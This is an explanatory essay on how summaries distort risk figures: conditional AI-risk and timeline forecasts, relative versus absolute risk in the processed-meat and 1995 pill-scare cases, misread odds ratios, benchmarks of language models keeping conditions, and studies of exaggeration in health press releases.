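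Further down, Gizmodo reported that roughly half of the optimists, meaning researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, gave extinction a "non-zero possibility". In the paper, 48% of the optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of *at least 5%*. That figure excludes optimists who gave a lower non-zero probability, such as 1%, so the share with non-zero answers could be considerably higher.

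The paper by Grace and colleagues already shortens "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction" in the heading above the three questions, "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" The full phrase includes extinction, so a respondent who gave it 5% can have given at most 5% to extinction alone. For the questions with a median of 5%, the median for extinction alone is therefore at most 5% and could be far lower.

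AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, concedes that "risk of extinction" can mislead as shorthand. The survey used the longer phrase because its organisers also wanted to cover futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive, so they don't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction. They see some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents wrote in other outcomes when invited to comment.

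A summary can also mistake a share of respondents for a probability, because both are percentages. According to the paper's abstract, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. A summary that shortened this to "a 38–51% chance of extinction" would present the share of researchers who passed a threshold as their estimate of the risk.

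*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) avoids that mistake by writing that roughly 40% of respondents gave a chance above 10% to "catastrophic outcomes from AI progress". But "catastrophic" could include disasters that humanity would survive and recover from, which the original questions were not about. The paper may also have left out a condition, because the 40% could be rounded from 37.8%, the share for the question that assumed HLMI. It could instead be rounded from 41.2%, the lowest share for the three questions without that condition.

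An accurate retelling can be short. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, quotes the general question in full and gives "a median response of 5%" and a mean of 16.2%. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was much higher, at 50.5%. The organisers had adapted the question by adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets. They list this among the possible reasons for the difference, along with a self-selected audience and the passage of more than two years. The added word works as a condition, and it would tend to raise answers if respondents took it to exclude futures in which people restrain AI.

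### The dispute over the survey's framing

The assumption about HLMI was also one of the main complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He pointed out that not every AI researcher expects anyone to build HLMI, and argued that almost any answer to a question that assumes HLMI exists could support an alarming conclusion. This is a good reason to keep the words "assuming HLMI exists" next to the answers. But the assumption does not explain the 5%, because the three questions without it had medians at least as high.

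Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction or what the AI could do by then. The question that named a mechanism had a higher median, which makes his objection harder to dismiss. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was important to find out whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

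AI Impacts also rejects the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to respond and so inflated the result. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 15% of the people contacted took part, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median answer was also 5%. The last result is the most persuasive, because people with little interest in the subject had little reason to take part just to raise the alarm.

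These replies concern who answered, not how firmly the respondents held their numbers. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed this effect only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a fair defence of 5% as a report of what AI researchers answered. But "there's a 5% chance" is a claim about the world, and supporting it would also require the researchers to be good at forecasting such things, which Grace and colleagues warn they probably are not.

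### Forecasts that hold in one scenario

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in November 2026. They all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The post's full title continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which leaves out the condition. The sentence after the forecast gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. It also leaves out the condition, so readers have to guess whether it still applies.

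If a slowdown would lower the probability, the unconditional figure depends on how likely a slowdown is. For example, if the probability is 50% without a slowdown (the middle of the range) and 5% with one, and a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening, the unconditional probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.41. The post also calls for an industry-wide pause, so the forecasters are trying to bring about the slowdown that their forecast assumes won't happen. If companies agreed to a pause and no such AI arrived in 2027, the forecast would remain untested, but people who remembered only the title would probably count it as a failure.

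*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, retold the forecast two days later under the headline "Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind: superhuman AI researcher may arrive next year" (translated). The headline omits the condition but also replaces "likely" with "may". This is defensible because an event that is likely without a slowdown is at least possible overall, unless a slowdown is certain. The article's body states the condition in full.

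The short description attached to the same page is less accurate. It says that the forecast for the superhuman researcher has moved forward by five months. In the original post, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if estimates by the AI evaluator METR are right, AI is speeding up research by an amount that one of their earlier scenarios did not reach until five months later. The description leaves out the condition and applies the five months to the forecast date for the superhuman researcher.

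That earlier scenario was also misunderstood. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told one detailed story about how superhuman AI might develop, with two alternative endings. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they did not know when artificial general intelligence would arrive. They wrote that 2027 had been their most likely single year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

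The most likely year can still be improbable. Suppose someone gives arrival a 5% chance in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but it has an 85% chance of being wrong. The cumulative chance of arrival is only 20% by the end of 2027 and doesn't pass 50% until 2030. A detailed scenario includes many events besides the date, and by the conjunction rule the whole scenario can't be more probable than its least probable part.

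Climate projections raise the same problem. Climate scientists usually calculate warming separately for several scenarios of future emissions, often without giving the scenarios a probability. Suppose a report gives a 90% chance of more than 3°C of warming by 2100 under high emissions and a 5% chance under low emissions. The headline "a 90% chance of more than 3°C" would be correct only if high emissions were certain. If these were the only two possibilities, the overall chance would be 22% if high emissions had a 20% chance, and 47.5% if they had a 50% chance. If the report gives no probabilities for the scenarios, the accurate short version is "90% if emissions stay high".

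### Testing whether models keep conditions

In *KEEP-Bench*, Man, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether language models keep conditions when they shorten a text. They built 1,364 cases from an existing set of questions that each take several facts to answer. They replaced real names with invented ones so that a model could not fill gaps from memory, and in each case they made one of the facts true only under a stated condition. Another paragraph in each text made clear that the fact did not hold in general. The texts averaged about 2,500 tokens, and most of the models cut them to about a twentieth of that length or less.

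The test's prompts included worked examples and an instruction to keep necessary qualifiers. A separate model, GPT-5.2, then judged whether the condition followed from the shortened text. Its judgements matched those of human annotators 93% of the time on a sample from across the benchmark.

| Model | Conditions kept | Condition and all other required facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.2% | 71.2% |
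| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.5% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 65.8% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.1% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 0.1% |

Larger models within a family did better. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better still. But even the best model tested left out about one condition in seven when explicitly told to keep them.

A model lost the point if it stated a claim without its condition, or if it left out both the claim and the condition. Leaving out both may make a summary less useful, but it doesn't mislead in the same way. The share of cases in which GPT-5.4-mini stated a conditional claim without its condition could therefore be anywhere up to about 50%.

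The benchmark also defines "condition" broadly. In one example, a region has 45,000 species of wildlife "according to Investigator Sel Varo's survey last century". A summary that drops this phrase loses the estimate's source and date, whereas one that drops "if parliament approves the money" loses a circumstance on which the outcome depends. Both omissions matter, but the reported percentages do not separate them. The texts are also fictional and do not test probabilities, so the results give only a rough idea of whether a summary of a drug trial would keep an eligibility rule.

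A separate set of 828 cases is closer to practical use. For each question, Man and colleagues collected real policy rules from four jurisdictions, including any thresholds, deadlines, exceptions and eligibility conditions the answer needed. Gemma-4-31B preserved all four rules in 65.8% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 65.0% and GPT-5.4-mini in 22.6%. A model could fail by dropping an exception or leaving out a whole jurisdiction, so these figures do not measure missing conditions alone either.

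They also varied the distance between related pieces of evidence, though not between a claim and its condition. Each question had two possible meanings, and the summary had to cover both. When the evidence for the two meanings moved from neighbouring paragraphs to opposite ends of the text, the share of summaries that kept both fell from 50.8% to 41.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.3% to 48.5% for Qwen3-8B. Gemma-4-E4B did worse at a middle distance but slightly better at the greatest one. Distance may also make conditions harder to keep, but these texts were only a few pages long, much shorter than a report that defines a scenario in its first chapter and gives the probabilities in its ninth.

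## When relative risk is read as absolute risk

A headline such as "New drug halves the risk of a stroke" compares the risk with the drug to the risk without it, but gives neither number. Readers who don't already know one of them can't tell how likely a stroke is. If a summary leaves out the risk without the drug, called the baseline risk, readers have to guess it, or they may mistake the comparison for a probability.

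### Four ways to compare two risks

Let p₀ be the baseline risk and p₁ the risk in the group that receives the treatment or exposure. Researchers compare the two in four common ways:

Relative risk = p₁ / p₀

Absolute difference = p₁ − p₀

Number needed to treat = 1 / (p₀ − p₁)

Odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

A relative risk of 0.5 is a 50% relative reduction, and a relative risk of 1.18 is an 18% relative increase. The number needed to treat is how many people must take a drug, on average, for one of them to avoid the outcome. For a harmful exposure, the number needed to harm is 1 / (p₁ − p₀). The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1.

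The table shows three hypothetical trials with 1,000 people in each group. The first two use percentages from *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, which describes a tool for teaching these measures.

| Events without the drug | Events with the drug | Relative risk | Absolute difference | Number needed to treat | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | −1 point | 100 | 0.49 |
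| 100 | 50 | 0.5 | −5 points | 20 | 0.47 |
| 800 | 400 | 0.5 | −40 points | 2.5 | 0.17 |

"Halves the risk" is true of all three drugs, although the third prevents 40 times as many events as the first. The odds ratio is close to the relative risk while the outcome is rare. In the last row it is only a third as large, and someone who took 0.17 for a relative risk would think that the drug prevents five events in six instead of one in two. A reader who knows the baseline can convert one into the other:

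Relative risk = odds ratio / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio)

Researchers use odds ratios partly because logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. An odds ratio also stays the same, apart from being inverted, whichever outcome is counted. The third drug halves the number of people who have the event, from 800 to 400, but triples the number who escape it, from 200 to 600. The odds ratio is 1/6 for having the event and 6 for escaping it.

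The percent sign can also be ambiguous. "The drug lowers the risk by 5%" could mean a drop of five percentage points, as in the second trial, where 10% becomes 5%, or a relative reduction of 5%, which would turn 10% into 9.5%. A summary that shortens "5 percentage points" to "5%" introduces this ambiguity.

### The 18% for processed meat

In October 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC, 2015) announced that every 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal (bowel) cancer by 18%. Its press release did not give the baseline risk, but it quoted Kurt Straif, head of the programme responsible, as saying that the risk to an individual "remains small".

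The Los Angeles Times' *What's the absolute risk of eating bacon?* (2015) gave the missing baseline risk. About 5% of Americans get colorectal cancer, and an 18% relative increase raises that to 5.9% (0.05 × 1.18 = 0.059). About 111 people would have to eat the extra meat for one more of them to get the disease.

People can misread the 18% in two ways. The cancer organisation UICC warned that many people would conclude that they had an 18% chance of bowel cancer if they ate processed meat. The Los Angeles Times described readers who would add 18 percentage points to their previous risk, raising it from 5% to 23%. Meat would have to multiply the risk by 3.6 to produce the first figure and by 4.6 to produce the second. In conditional probability notation, the finding is that P(cancer | meat) is 1.18 times P(cancer | no meat), and the first misreading turns this into P(cancer | meat) = 0.18.

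Even the 5.9% figure is approximate because, as the newspaper acknowledged, the 5% average already includes people who eat processed meat. If half of Americans ate 50 grams a day and the rest ate none, a 5% average would mean a risk of about 5.4% for those who ate it and 4.6% for those who didn't. This correction is much smaller than the error of reading 18% as the absolute risk.

The choice of baseline matters more. UICC used an Australian figure, an 8.2% chance of a bowel cancer diagnosis for people who live to 85, which an 18% increase raises to 9.7%. Measuring risk over a shorter period gives much smaller numbers. *Bacon, sandwich ham and salami* (Patrick and Johnson, 2019, updated 2024) describes a 2020 study that followed half a million British adults for almost seven years. Of every 10,000 people who ate less than 11 grams of red and processed meat a day, 45 developed bowel cancer.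 Among those who averaged 79 grams, 14 more per 10,000 did. The relative increase was 32%, well above IARC's 18%, but the absolute difference was only 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.9 in the American calculation. The two comparisons involve different amounts and kinds of meat, but most of the contrast comes from measuring one risk over seven years and the other over a lifetime.

An absolute risk can also mislead if it is given without its time frame. One reader of an earlier version of the article called its relative increase of 20% "grossly misleading" because the actual difference was only 0.08%. That difference covered only the years of the study, but people eat bacon for much longer.

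Ranking dangers by relative risk can also put them in the wrong order. The Los Angeles Times cites research in which children who had several CT scans were three times as likely to develop leukaemia or brain cancer. Because these cancers are rare in children, tripling the risk meant about one additional case of each per 10,000 children. The 18% increase in risk for processed meat comes to about 90 additional cases per 10,000 people over a lifetime.

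### Strong evidence for a small risk

IARC also put processed meat in Group 1, which requires sufficient evidence that something causes cancer in humans. Smoking and alcohol are in the same group. The groups reflect how strong the evidence is, so anyone who reads them as levels of danger will wrongly conclude that bacon is as dangerous as cigarettes. According to UICC, men who smoke have about 20 times the lung cancer risk of men who don't, a relative increase of 1,900%.

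IARC's groups rank how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer at all, which specialists call hazard assessment. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) explains that the groups do not measure how likely cancer is at a given level of exposure. Patrick and Johnson compare banana skins with cars. Both definitely cause accidents, so a system like IARC's would put them in the same category, although cars cause far more accidents and far worse ones.

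IARC's experts were close to certain that processed meat can cause bowel cancer, but the probability that a particular person who eats it will get bowel cancer is about 6% on the American figures. A summary that presents the experts' near-certainty as that person's chance of getting cancer is an example of proposition drift, even if every number in it is unchanged.

What a hedge refers to can change in the same way. IARC classified red meat as "probably carcinogenic to humans", where "probably" describes how confident the experts are that red meat causes cancer in anybody, not how likely a person who eats it is to get cancer. If new studies moved red meat into Group 1 ("carcinogenic to humans"), the evidence would be stronger, but eating red meat would be no more dangerous than before.

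*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) blames the alarm over the 2015 announcement largely on a failure to make this distinction clear. The missing baseline probably contributed too. A reader who saw "causes cancer" next to "18%" could have overestimated the danger for either reason.

### The pill warning of 1995

On 19 October 1995, the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned doctors about "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contain the hormones gestodene or desogestrel. These pills carried about twice the risk of venous thromboembolism, a blood clot in a vein that can be fatal, as older pills. According to Scientific American's *Knowing Your Chances*, letters went to 190,000 general practitioners, pharmacists and directors of public health, and the committee made an emergency announcement to the media. Four days later, the government's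 Chief Medical Officer repeated "twice the risk" in *Anatomy of a Pill scare* (Calman, 1995). He called the risks of all contraceptive pills small but gave no figure, and advised women to continue their current course and see a doctor before it ended.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Just a Numbers Game?* puts the absolute risk at about 1 in 7,000 for women on the older pills and 2 in 7,000 for women on the newer ones. The relative increase was 100%, and the absolute increase was about 0.014 percentage points. According to The Independent's *The risks of telling all*, the committee had also announced an absolute rate, so journalists could have found it.

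Women who were told that the pill carried twice the risk had to guess what the risk had been before it doubled. Doubling a negligible risk leaves it negligible, but a woman who guessed that the risk was already worrying had a reason to stop taking the pill. This differs from the meat example, where people mistook the 18% for a probability, because nobody could mistake "twice" for one.

Many women did stop taking the pill. *Abortions leapt after Pill scare* (Laurance, 1997) reports official estimates of 30,000 extra conceptions and 10,000 extra abortions, and a suggestion that one pill user in twenty may have stopped because of the warning. Scientific American gives 13,000 extra abortions, and The Independent's *A bitter pill to swallow* gives 14,000, along with 12,500 extra births. Each of these figures depends on an assumption about how many abortions there would have been without the warning.

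Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, addressed that problem by comparing conceptions shortly before and after the announcement, adjusting for the season and the mother's age. They found that conceptions rose by about 7%, abortions by 9% and births by 6–7%. Women under 25 and women of lower socioeconomic status accounted for most of the effect.

The warning was meant to prevent clots, but it may have caused some among women who stopped taking a newer pill and became pregnant. Ann Furedi, then director of the Birth Control Trust, a charity, pointed out that pregnancy carries about twice the clot risk of the newer pills. On the figures above, clots would affect 1 in 7,000 women on an older pill, 2 in 7,000 on a newer one and 4 in 7,000 during pregnancy.

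Del Bono and colleagues write that new evidence later disproved the original finding about clots. Hollander, in *Most Refined Analysis to Date Confirms Link*, describes an analysis of a large British database that supported it. The rate was 37–41 cases per 100,000 women per year on the newer pills and 20–23 on an older type, which is slightly less than double, or about one additional case a year for every 5,600 women. This disagreement doesn't affect the example, because even a correct relative risk would not have told women the baseline risk.

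It is less certain how much of the harm came from the format. There was no comparison group that heard the absolute risk instead, so the data reflect the whole episode, including a leak to broadcasters that meant some patients heard the news before their doctors did. The Independent also reports that abortions in the Netherlands rose by 22% after a pill scare in 1977. "One extra case in 7,000 women" would plausibly have frightened fewer people, but experiments on formats are better evidence for that than the scare itself.

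### What readers do with each format

Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011) reviewed 35 such studies for the medical research network Cochrane in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*. The participants, who included patients and health professionals, understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well. But they judged the same benefit to be larger, and found it more persuasive, when it was expressed as a relative reduction. Most of these studies used hypothetical decisions, so they show more about people's impressions than about what patients do.

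Berry and colleagues (2006) ran an experiment using a scenario based on the pill scare. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* reports that they recruited 268 women aged 18 to 45 in Reading, England. Each woman read about the increased risk as a relative risk, an absolute risk or a number needed to harm, with or without the baseline risk. Women who were given the baseline estimated the risk more accurately, though still far too high, and the format made no difference for them. Among women who weren't given the baseline, those who saw the absolute risk did best.

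This result suggests that a summary can safely keep a relative risk if it also keeps the baseline risk. It also suggests that, at least for the general public, the number needed to harm is less useful than its popularity in medicine implies.

The relative risk is worth keeping because it often carries over to other populations. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for researchers, notes that relative risks tend to vary less between populations than absolute risks do. For example, the classic risk factors for heart disease had similar relative risks among men in Northern Ireland, France, Germany and the United States, although their underlying risk of the disease differed substantially. Readers can therefore apply a relative risk to their own baseline, whereas an absolute difference from another country may not apply to them. The guideline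 recommends that researchers consider adding the absolute risk over a meaningful period. Its example is an estimate that ten years of one type of hormone replacement therapy leads to five additional breast cancers per 1,000 users.

Absolute differences can also make a public health problem look trivial. A rise of 0.9 percentage points is small for one person, but it would mean 9,000 more cases in every million people who ate that much. In 2015, IARC's Straif described the individual risk as small and the overall effect as important for public health.

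Another motive for choosing the relative figure is that it can sound more dramatic. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, which reports a study with the BBC, contrasts "drug cuts risk by half" with the less dramatic "drug cuts risk by one percentage point", although both can describe the same result. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives a real example from breast cancer screening. If about 4 women in 1,000 would die of the disease without screening and 3 with it, "reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%" describes the same finding as one fewer death per 1,000 women.

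### A percentage of what?

Giving an absolute risk solves the problem only if readers know what the percentage is a percentage of. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues tested whether people knew this for "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" in a 2005 study. They surveyed pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York, cities in countries where the public had seen different amounts of probability forecasting. The pedestrians first explained the forecast in their own words, then chose whether the 30% was a share of the time, of the area or of days like tomorrow.

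A majority gave the meteorologists' meaning, which refers to days, only in New York. In all four European cities, people rated it the least appropriate of the three. They preferred the interpretation that it would rain 30% of the time, followed by rain over 30% of the area. Most of the Europeans had therefore attached the number to a claim the forecasters never made. This may not have led to worse decisions about umbrellas, since 30% may work well enough as a rough signal of how wet the day might be.

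A summary that copies "a 30% chance of rain" word for word also copies its ambiguity about what the 30% refers to. "A 5% risk of bowel cancer" is ambiguous too, since it could refer to all Americans or only to those who eat no processed meat, and to a lifetime or a decade. "About 5 in every 100 Americans get bowel cancer at some point in their lives" is slightly longer but specifies both the group and the period.

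### An odds ratio in research on AI summaries

The same difficulty arises with numbers reported in research on AI summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether language models widen the conclusions of scientific papers. They report that summaries by LLaMA 3.3 70B were "39 times" more likely than the original abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion. This can't be literally true, because 20 of the 100 medical abstracts that the model summarised already contained such a conclusion. Even if every summary had contained one, the ratio would have been only 5.

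The 39 is an odds ratio. With the simplest prompt, 89 of the model's 100 summaries had a generalised conclusion, and the measures defined above give:

Relative risk = 0.89 / 0.20 = 4.45

Absolute difference = 89% − 20% = 69 percentage points

Odds ratio = (89 / 11) / (20 / 80) ≈ 32

The result is still dramatic, and the relative risk of 4.45 is close to the maximum possible. But the correct description is "more than four times as likely", not "39 times as likely". The paper's abstract uses the same wording when it compares the AI summaries with ones written by human experts, describing an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely".

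Peters and Chin-Yee's odds ratio is 39, while the one calculated from the counts is 32. Their statistical model gives each abstract its own starting odds, because some abstracts lend themselves to a generalised conclusion more than others, and estimates how much the odds change for a given abstract. The simple calculation pools all the abstracts first, which usually brings an odds ratio closer to 1.

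In a constructed example, half of a set of abstracts are cautious and half are bolder. AI summaries raise the chance of a generalised conclusion from 10% to 50% for the cautious abstracts and from 50% to 90% for the bolder ones. The odds go from 1/9 to 1 in the first half and from 1 to 9 in the second, so the odds ratio is 9 in both. Across the whole set, the chance rises from 30% to 70%, and the odds ratio is (7/3) / (3/7), or about 5.4. Both ratios are correct, but the 9 applies to each kind of abstract and the 5.4 to the whole set.

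The statistical model also adjusted for the prompt, the temperature (which controls how random a language model's output is) and repeated tests. It used other language models' summaries and 100 further abstracts, from general science journals, which LLaMA 3.3 did not summarise. The adjustments and the extra data could also have moved the figure away from 32.

An AI system that summarises this paper could repeat "39 times more likely" and be faithful to its source. To correct the claim, it would have to detect that the paper presents an odds ratio as a relative risk, and then find the 20% and the 89% in a table.

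### Testing models on risk figures

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested a simpler skill, choosing words for a probability. They gave nine language models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4, sets of 100 numbers representing a forecasting system's output. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The forecasts concerned floods, cancer, allergic reactions to drugs, gambling, restaurants and the northern lights.

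The models usually gave the same answer to repeated input, but their phrases did not reliably follow the order of the numbers. For instance, a model might call one probability "likely" and a higher one "unlikely". The models did worse on certainty than on likelihood. Giving them the key statistics, instead of having them work these out from the 100 numbers, made them less sensitive to the subject of the forecast but did not solve the problem.

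Each task involved a single probability, so the test couldn't show whether models drop a baseline or misread a relative risk. The lowest likelihood in the test was 5%, about 175 times the clot risk on the newer pills. A model that did well could therefore still summarise "2 in 7,000 instead of 1 in 7,000" in a medical paper as "double the risk".

A test of that error would need sources that state the baseline, the number of people and the period. IARC's press release would be unsuitable because it gives no baseline for a model to drop. The test would also have to score the three details separately. "The risk rises from 0.45% to 0.59%" keeps the baseline of the British meat study but omits the period, and a reader who took those figures for lifetime risks would think bowel cancer is about a tenth as common as it is.

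## How often press releases and journalists change scientific claims

Press officers and journalists summarized scientific papers for the public long before language models did, and researchers have compared hundreds of their summaries with the original papers. The error rates in those summaries are a natural standard for judging AI summaries. The comparisons mostly concern health research. They count changes such as presenting a correlation as a cause or applying a result from mice to people, but do not track changes to probabilities, conditions or baseline risks.

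Brechman, Lee and Cappella (2009), in *Lost in Translation?*, compared 23 press releases about the genetics of cancer, smoking and obesity with the 71 news stories that followed. They found no clear tendency for the stories to exaggerate how far genes determine a person's fate more than the releases did, although earlier researchers had accused journalists of this exaggeration. Some faults usually blamed on journalists, such as missing details and phrases like "fat gene", were already in the releases. Brechman and colleagues did not compare the releases with the scientific papers, so they could not tell whether press officers had introduced these faults or copied them.

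### From paper to press release to news story

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases on health-related studies with the papers behind them and 668 related news stories. Twenty leading British universities had issued the releases in 2011. Coding each set of documents took three to four hours.

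The coders looked for three kinds of change. The first was advice, which they graded from none to explicit advice to the public. The second was a conclusion about humans drawn from a study of animals, cells or simulations. The third was a causal claim drawn from a study that found only a correlation, which they graded on a seven-point scale. On that scale, saying wine is "associated with" cancer ranks below saying it "might increase" the risk, which ranks below saying it "increases" the risk. The coders took the main claim of each release or news story from its title and first two sentences, and counted it as exaggerated if it was stronger than the strongest statement in the paper's abstract or discussion.

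The published rates do not separate changes to the proposition ("associated with" becomes "increases") from lost hedges ("might increase" becomes "increases").

The same group repeated the work twice. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covers 534 releases from 2011 by journals such as The Lancet, Science and Nature. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) covers 348 releases from 2014 and 2015, again from universities.

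| Releases | Type of exaggeration | Share of releases | Share of news, if the release exaggerated | Share of news, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Journals, 2011 | Causal claim | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Causal claim | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Universities, 2011 | Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Animals to humans | 21% | 72% | 9% |
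| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |

The results for causal claims are the most consistent. In the first study, a news story was about 4.5 times as likely to overstate causation if the press release had done so (the odds ratio is 20). Based on those figures, about 70% of the news stories that overstated causation came from a release that also overstated it.

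Press releases became less likely to draw conclusions about humans from animal research. Bratton and colleagues suggest this is because most of these universities signed an agreement in 2014 to mention animals, which some press offices had avoided doing so as not to draw attention to their laboratories.

The link for advice disappeared in the later sample, probably because the category was badly defined. If a paper reports that chocolate may protect against a disease, a responsible press officer might add a warning not to eat too much. The coders had to count that warning as exaggerated advice, because the paper didn't contain it.

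### Did the releases cause the exaggeration?

Sumner and colleagues found only a correlation between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news stories. Reporting that press releases make journalists exaggerate would treat that correlation as causal, which is one of the errors they counted. A journalist who never saw the release might exaggerate in the same way, because some findings are easy to overstate. For example, a study of stress in pregnant mice makes most readers think of pregnant women, whatever the press officer writes.

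There is good evidence, though, that journalists rely on releases. *When Medical News Comes from Press Releases* (Taylor, Long and colleagues, 2015) traced 312 news reports of one paper on processed meat and pancreatic cancer. Many were close copies, and the content of more than 85% of them seemed to come from three sources: the journal's press release, a BBC story and an article on the health service's website.

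In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial to test whether the wording of press releases affects the wording of news stories. Nine British press offices sent the team 312 draft releases, which the team randomly assigned to four groups. For the first group, the team suggested wording that matched the evidence, with cautious claims for observational studies and direct claims for experiments. For the second, it suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect. The third group received both suggestions, and the control group received an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any suggestion. The team then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each came from.

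Only comparing the groups as assigned keeps the benefit of randomisation, and that comparison showed little difference. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories when the team had set out to correct the release's claims, and in 52% when it had not. The difference came from the group with both suggestions (62%), since the group with only the claim correction had 49%, slightly below the control group's 52%. The main claims in the text matched the evidence in 62% and 60% of stories, a difference that could easily be chance.

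Comparing releases by their final content gave a much larger difference. The main claims in the news matched the evidence 67% of the time when the release's main claims did, and 39% of the time when the release's did not. But this comparison ignores the random assignment, so it has the same weakness as the earlier studies.

The two results are compatible. Many press officers had already adopted cautious wording before the team suggested any, and they rejected some of the suggestions. As a result, the main claims in releases on observational studies matched the evidence in 91% of cases with the intervention and 82% without it, a difference of only 9 percentage points. If good wording in a release raises the chance of good wording in the news by 28 points (from 39% to 67%), a 9-point difference between releases should produce a difference of about 2.5 points in the news (0.09 × 0.28 ≈ 0.025).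 The trial found a difference of 2 points, which is consistent with journalists largely following the release, but also with the release's wording having no effect on the news text.

About 20% of news stories explained whether the study could show cause and effect when the press release did, compared with under 1% when it didn't. Cautious claims did not noticeably reduce coverage. In the assigned groups, 55% of releases led to news both with and without the corrections. Most earlier studies also found no clear gain in coverage from exaggeration, although a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues describe found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news.

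Publicity may have reduced overstatement before the trial. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of press releases that overstated causal claims fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first Sumner paper attracted wide attention. The margins of error for the two years overlap, and the fall in exaggerated news was not statistically significant.

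### Comparing single sentences

The Cardiff researchers compared whole documents by hand, which is too slow for large samples. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (Wright, Pei and colleagues, 2022) introduced SPICED, a dataset of paired individual sentences. The sentences came from papers, news stories and tweets linked by Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research. A language model picked out the sentences that stated results or conclusions. Pairing each of these sentences in a paper with each one in the related news stories produced 45.7 million pairs, but in most of them the two sentences described different findings.

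Wright and colleagues therefore used a second model to score how similar the sentences in each pair were, and sampled pairs evenly from the middle of the range. People with a degree in a relevant field rated 3,600 pairs, a third of them involving tweets, from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (completely the same). Another 2,400 pairs were so similar or so different that the team labelled them automatically.

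The rating measures how much information two sentences share, not whether the second reports the first fairly. In one of the paper's examples, the finding is that people who consume more magnesium have a lower risk of stroke, heart failure, diabetes and death. A tweet about it reads "#Magnesium saves lives". The tweet is clearly about the same finding, but it turns an association into a cause and leaves out the details.

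Wright and colleagues also used models trained to detect certainty and exaggeration to compare 1.1 million matched pairs from news stories and papers. Journalists tended to tone down findings from abstracts but overstate findings from limitations sections, possibly because scientists write more cautiously in those sections. Anyone who checks news stories only against abstracts will miss the overstatement.

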